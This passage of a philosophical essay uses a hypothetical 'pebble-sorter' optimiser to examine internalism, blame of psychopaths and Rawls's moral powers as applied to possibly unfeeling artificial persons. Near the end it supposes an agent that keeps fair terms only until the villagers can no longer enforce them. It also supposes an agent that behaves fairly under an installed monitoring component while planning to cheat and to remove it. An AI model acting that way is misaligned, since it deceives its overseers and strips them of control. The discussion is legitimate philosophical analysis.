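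Psychopaths are often impulsive too. In a 1987 experiment, Joseph Newman and colleagues had prisoners play a card game that they were more and more likely to lose. The psychopaths played longer and lost more money than the other prisoners, but they did about as well when they had to wait five seconds after seeing each result. Impulsiveness can't excuse a pebble-sorter that has planned for thirty years.

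Some people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may be closer to the pebble-sorter. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that these patients refute internalism. They reason normally about moral questions and give ordinary answers, but often fail to act on them. Their skin doesn't show the usual response to emotionally charged material, which she takes as a sign that they lack motivation. Critics reply that the patients may be motivated, or may only be using moral words in Hare's "inverted commas" sense. Patients injured as adults generally aren't violent, perhaps because their moral judgements still motivate them a little or because they have kept their old habits.

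None of these groups combines perfect moral knowledge with excellent self-control and complete indifference to morality. They can show how humans may know what is right without being motivated to do it, but not whether a mind like the pebble-sorter's is possible.

### Whether the villagers can blame it

*Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes a dispute over whether people need only be able to reason and govern themselves to be responsible for what they do, or must also be able to respond to moral reasons. Semler takes the second view.

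Gary Watson thinks there are two kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it shows what they are like, so that others can call them cruel or generous for doing it. They are accountable for it if others can also make moral demands on them and resent them for ignoring those demands. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice a pedestrian because he is looking at himself in the mirror. He is plainly vain, but that doesn't settle whether he is guilty of a crime.

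Watson thinks psychopaths can be cruel but aren't accountable, because they can't take part in the mutual recognition that moral demands require. David Shoemaker adds a third kind of responsibility, answerability, which depends on being able to weigh reasons and justify a choice. He thinks accountability requires being able to take other people's interests and feelings seriously. The pebble-sorter can say exactly why it is digging and what would have changed its mind, so it seems answerable but not accountable.

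In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) argues that psychopaths deserve ordinary blame. He imagines two people who each injure someone to get what they want, without thinking about whether this is justified. One could have seen that it was wrong, but the other is a psychopath and couldn't. Both knew they would hurt their victim and acted for the same reason. Talbert doesn't see why an ability the first person never used should make resentment justified only towards that person.

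The philosopher Dana Nelkin disagrees, and doesn't even think that psychopaths are cruel. She compares them with Psychlops, a simple creature that Watson invented. It can make judgements like "this thing's flavour is a reason to eat it", but nothing else matters to it when it decides what to do. If it kills someone, it is ferocious but not malicious. Watson thinks psychopaths are different because they have complex relationships with other people and can deliberately set themselves against those people. The pebble-sorter has had complex relationships with the villagers for thirty years, but it has nothing against them and takes no pleasure in their deaths. It seems fair to call it ruthless, but not cruel.

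Nelkin thinks blameworthy indifference involves knowing a moral fact and not caring about it. Talbert points out that many ordinary wrongdoers don't know the relevant moral fact when they act, even if they could have. Someone who knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway fits Nelkin's description best, and this seems to describe the pebble-sorter better than any psychopath. Nelkin could reply that the pebble-sorter knows what the villagers count as a reason but doesn't understand that their interests give *it* a reason. Whether she would blame it therefore depends on whether their interests do give it a reason.

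Levy (2014) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that psychopaths don't deserve full blame even if they know what morality requires. If they learned the rule against harming people without fully understanding what harm means to the victim, breaking it expresses less ill will than it would in someone else. This would partly excuse a pebble-sorter that had never suffered, but not one that knew from experience what it was doing to the villagers.

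Another argument relies on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that someone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. The pebble-sorter would leave the valley alone if the villagers offered it enough gravel elsewhere, so on this view it could also do so for their sake. But a vending machine can respond to coins without being able to respond to thirst. Similarly, the pebble-sorter has the self-control to stop digging, but that isn't evidence that the villagers' deaths could ever make it stop.

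Even if the pebble-sorter deserves blame, demanding that it recognise what it has done may be pointless. Bagley illustrates this with a scene from E. M. Forster's *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox won't let his wife Margaret's sister spend a night in one of his houses, because she has had a lover. Henry once had a mistress, and Margaret forgave him. She seizes his hands and demands that he see the connection. When he accuses her of blackmail, she lets go and stops being angry, and she later tells him she means to leave.

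Bagley thinks Margaret's anger makes sense only while something in Henry might still lead him to recognise what he has done. He thinks it would be demeaning to keep demanding recognition from someone who could never give it, because that would let the person go on causing pain. The villagers can still condemn the pebble-sorter, warn other villages about it and refuse to deal with it. They may also be angry, but it would make more sense to express their anger to one another.

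The same holds for gratitude. Talbert discusses a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people happy, though not for their sake. He thinks something like gratitude to such a person would be reasonable, because the person is attracted to something good. The pebble-sorter that carried the injured woman out of the quarry wasn't attracted to anything good in that sense, so she has little reason to thank it, even though she should be relieved.

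### Being rational and being reasonable

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), a book about how people with deeply different beliefs about life could share a just society, the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished being rational from being reasonable. Rational people know what they want and pursue it sensibly. Reasonable people are also willing to propose fair terms and keep to them if others do, because they accept that other people's claims count independently of their own aims. The pebble-sorter is as rational as anyone could be, but it isn't reasonable in this sense, because it keeps to fair terms only for the sake of heaps.

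Rawls linked this distinction to two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair principles of cooperation. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. Rawls thought that anyone with enough of both powers counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of justice.

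In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They ask what purpose each power serves in Rawls's theory and whether something without feelings could serve the same purpose. They don't think current AI systems have the two powers, but they think people might be able to build ones that do.

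Understanding and applying principles don't seem to require feelings. Acting from justice is a harder case, because Rawls distinguished it from merely doing what justice requires. He wanted to rule out a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that people keep only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think such an arrangement is a problem because it breaks down when interests change, not because people lack warm feelings about it. On their reading, an agent acts from justice if it would keep to fair principles even when breaking them would benefit it. They suggest testing whether an AI system supports the same rules when it is in the minority as when it is in the majority. They add that nobody can directly observe human motives either, so it would be unfair to demand proof of pure motives only from machines.

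For the second power, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. Rawls would have to accept that she has a conception of the good, even though it isn't about feelings. A critic might say that nothing can be good or bad for a system that doesn't feel. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this objection assumes a disputed theory of well-being, and that Rawls wanted to avoid taking sides in such disputes in his account of persons.

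If they are right, an unfeeling pebble-sorter could in principle count as a person. It might have the second power already, since it has a life's work and pebble-sorters can change their minds about which heaps are correct. But if it is fair only as a means, it has no sense of justice, even after thirty years of honest dealing. Its agreement with the villagers was a *modus vivendi* that lasted until the villagers had nothing left to bargain with.

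The account is weaker on agents that are reliable for the wrong reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a system's commitment to justice could partly consist of a separate component that watches for unfair plans and blocks them. Suppose the villagers installed such a component in the pebble-sorter. It would behave fairly in every test, but it would still think up ways to cheat, and it would remove the component if it could. Its reliability would not give it a sense of justice, just as a thief doesn't acquire one because his neighbours lock him in every night.

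Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer by widening the test. An agent with a sense of justice should keep to fair principles even when it could gain by breaking them, and even when it could remove whatever makes it follow them. The thief would fail, because he would leave as soon as he found the key. An agent that passed would have to value fairness for its own sake, at least in the sense of being guided by it, but passing wouldn't show that it felt anything.

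### Dealing with it without blame

The villagers can defend themselves without settling any of this. The philosopher John Danaher (2015), writing for IEET, points out that psychopaths may warrant punishment or confinement even if they don't deserve moral blame, provided the punishment is meant to prevent future harm. Punishment meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve would still require blame.

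Bagley distinguishes the blame that demands recognition from "punitive" blame, which only has to make an offence unattractive. In the film *The Big Lebowski*, Walter smashes up a car to show a teenager what happens to people who cross him. He would like the boy to respect his rights, but he will accept the boy being afraid of him instead. Suppose the pebble-sorter can gain five heaps by stealing gravel from a field at night, and the villagers catch half of all thieves. If they scatter more than ten of its heaps whenever they catch it, it will lose heaps on average by stealing. The villagers can deter it this way without persuading it that theft is wrong, and it will respond to the penalty more reliably than many people would.

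The villagers can also bargain with it or hold it to rules. If its digging floods a cellar, they can require it to pay for the damage, just as courts sometimes make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. They should tell it the rules in advance and not punish it more than they need to, in case they can wrong it. But penalties, bargains and rules work only while the villagers can enforce them or have something to offer, and by the time the digging starts they can't enforce anything and have nothing to offer.

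### If it comes to value fairness for itself

The pebble-sorter might instead have come to value fairness as an end during those thirty years, by one of the routes from means to ends. The table compares what each view implies about the pebble-sorter before and after this change.

| View | Fair only as a means | Values fairness for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational internalism | Only reports what others call wrong | Can sincerely judge that cheating is wrong |
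| Motivational externalism | Can sincerely judge that cheating is wrong, but doesn't care | Can make the same judgement, and cares |
| All reasons are internal | Has no reason to be fair when cheating brings more heaps | Has a reason to be fair even then |
| Scanlon | Has a reason to be fair, and is open to blame for ignoring it | Has the same reason, and now recognises it |
| Darwall | Not accountable, because it recognises nobody's authority to make demands | Accountable if it also accepts that others can demand fairness |
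| Watson and Shoemaker | Its ruthlessness is its own, but it isn't accountable | Accountable if it can also take others and their demands seriously |
| Rawls | Rational but not reasonable | Reasonable if it also accepts that others' claims count in their own right |

Several of these verdicts depend on what the optimiser has come to value. A pebble-sorter might like equal shares in the way it likes prime numbers. If it had ten doses of medicine and the villagers had twelve, it might pour two of theirs away and be satisfied. It would value a kind of fairness for its own sake, but it would have no more regard for the villagers than before. To be accountable on Darwall's view, it would have to see that the villagers were entitled to object.

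The pebble-sorter might also value fairness but value heaps more. Suppose it would give up 100 heaps to avoid wronging the villagers, and their valley contains enough gravel for 1,000. It will still dig, and the villagers will still lose their homes, but it now has a reason not to dig, even on Williams's view. It is more like an ordinary wrongdoer, who cares about doing right but cares more about something else. It now makes sense for the villagers to demand that it stop, because in their anger they could appeal to a motive it has.
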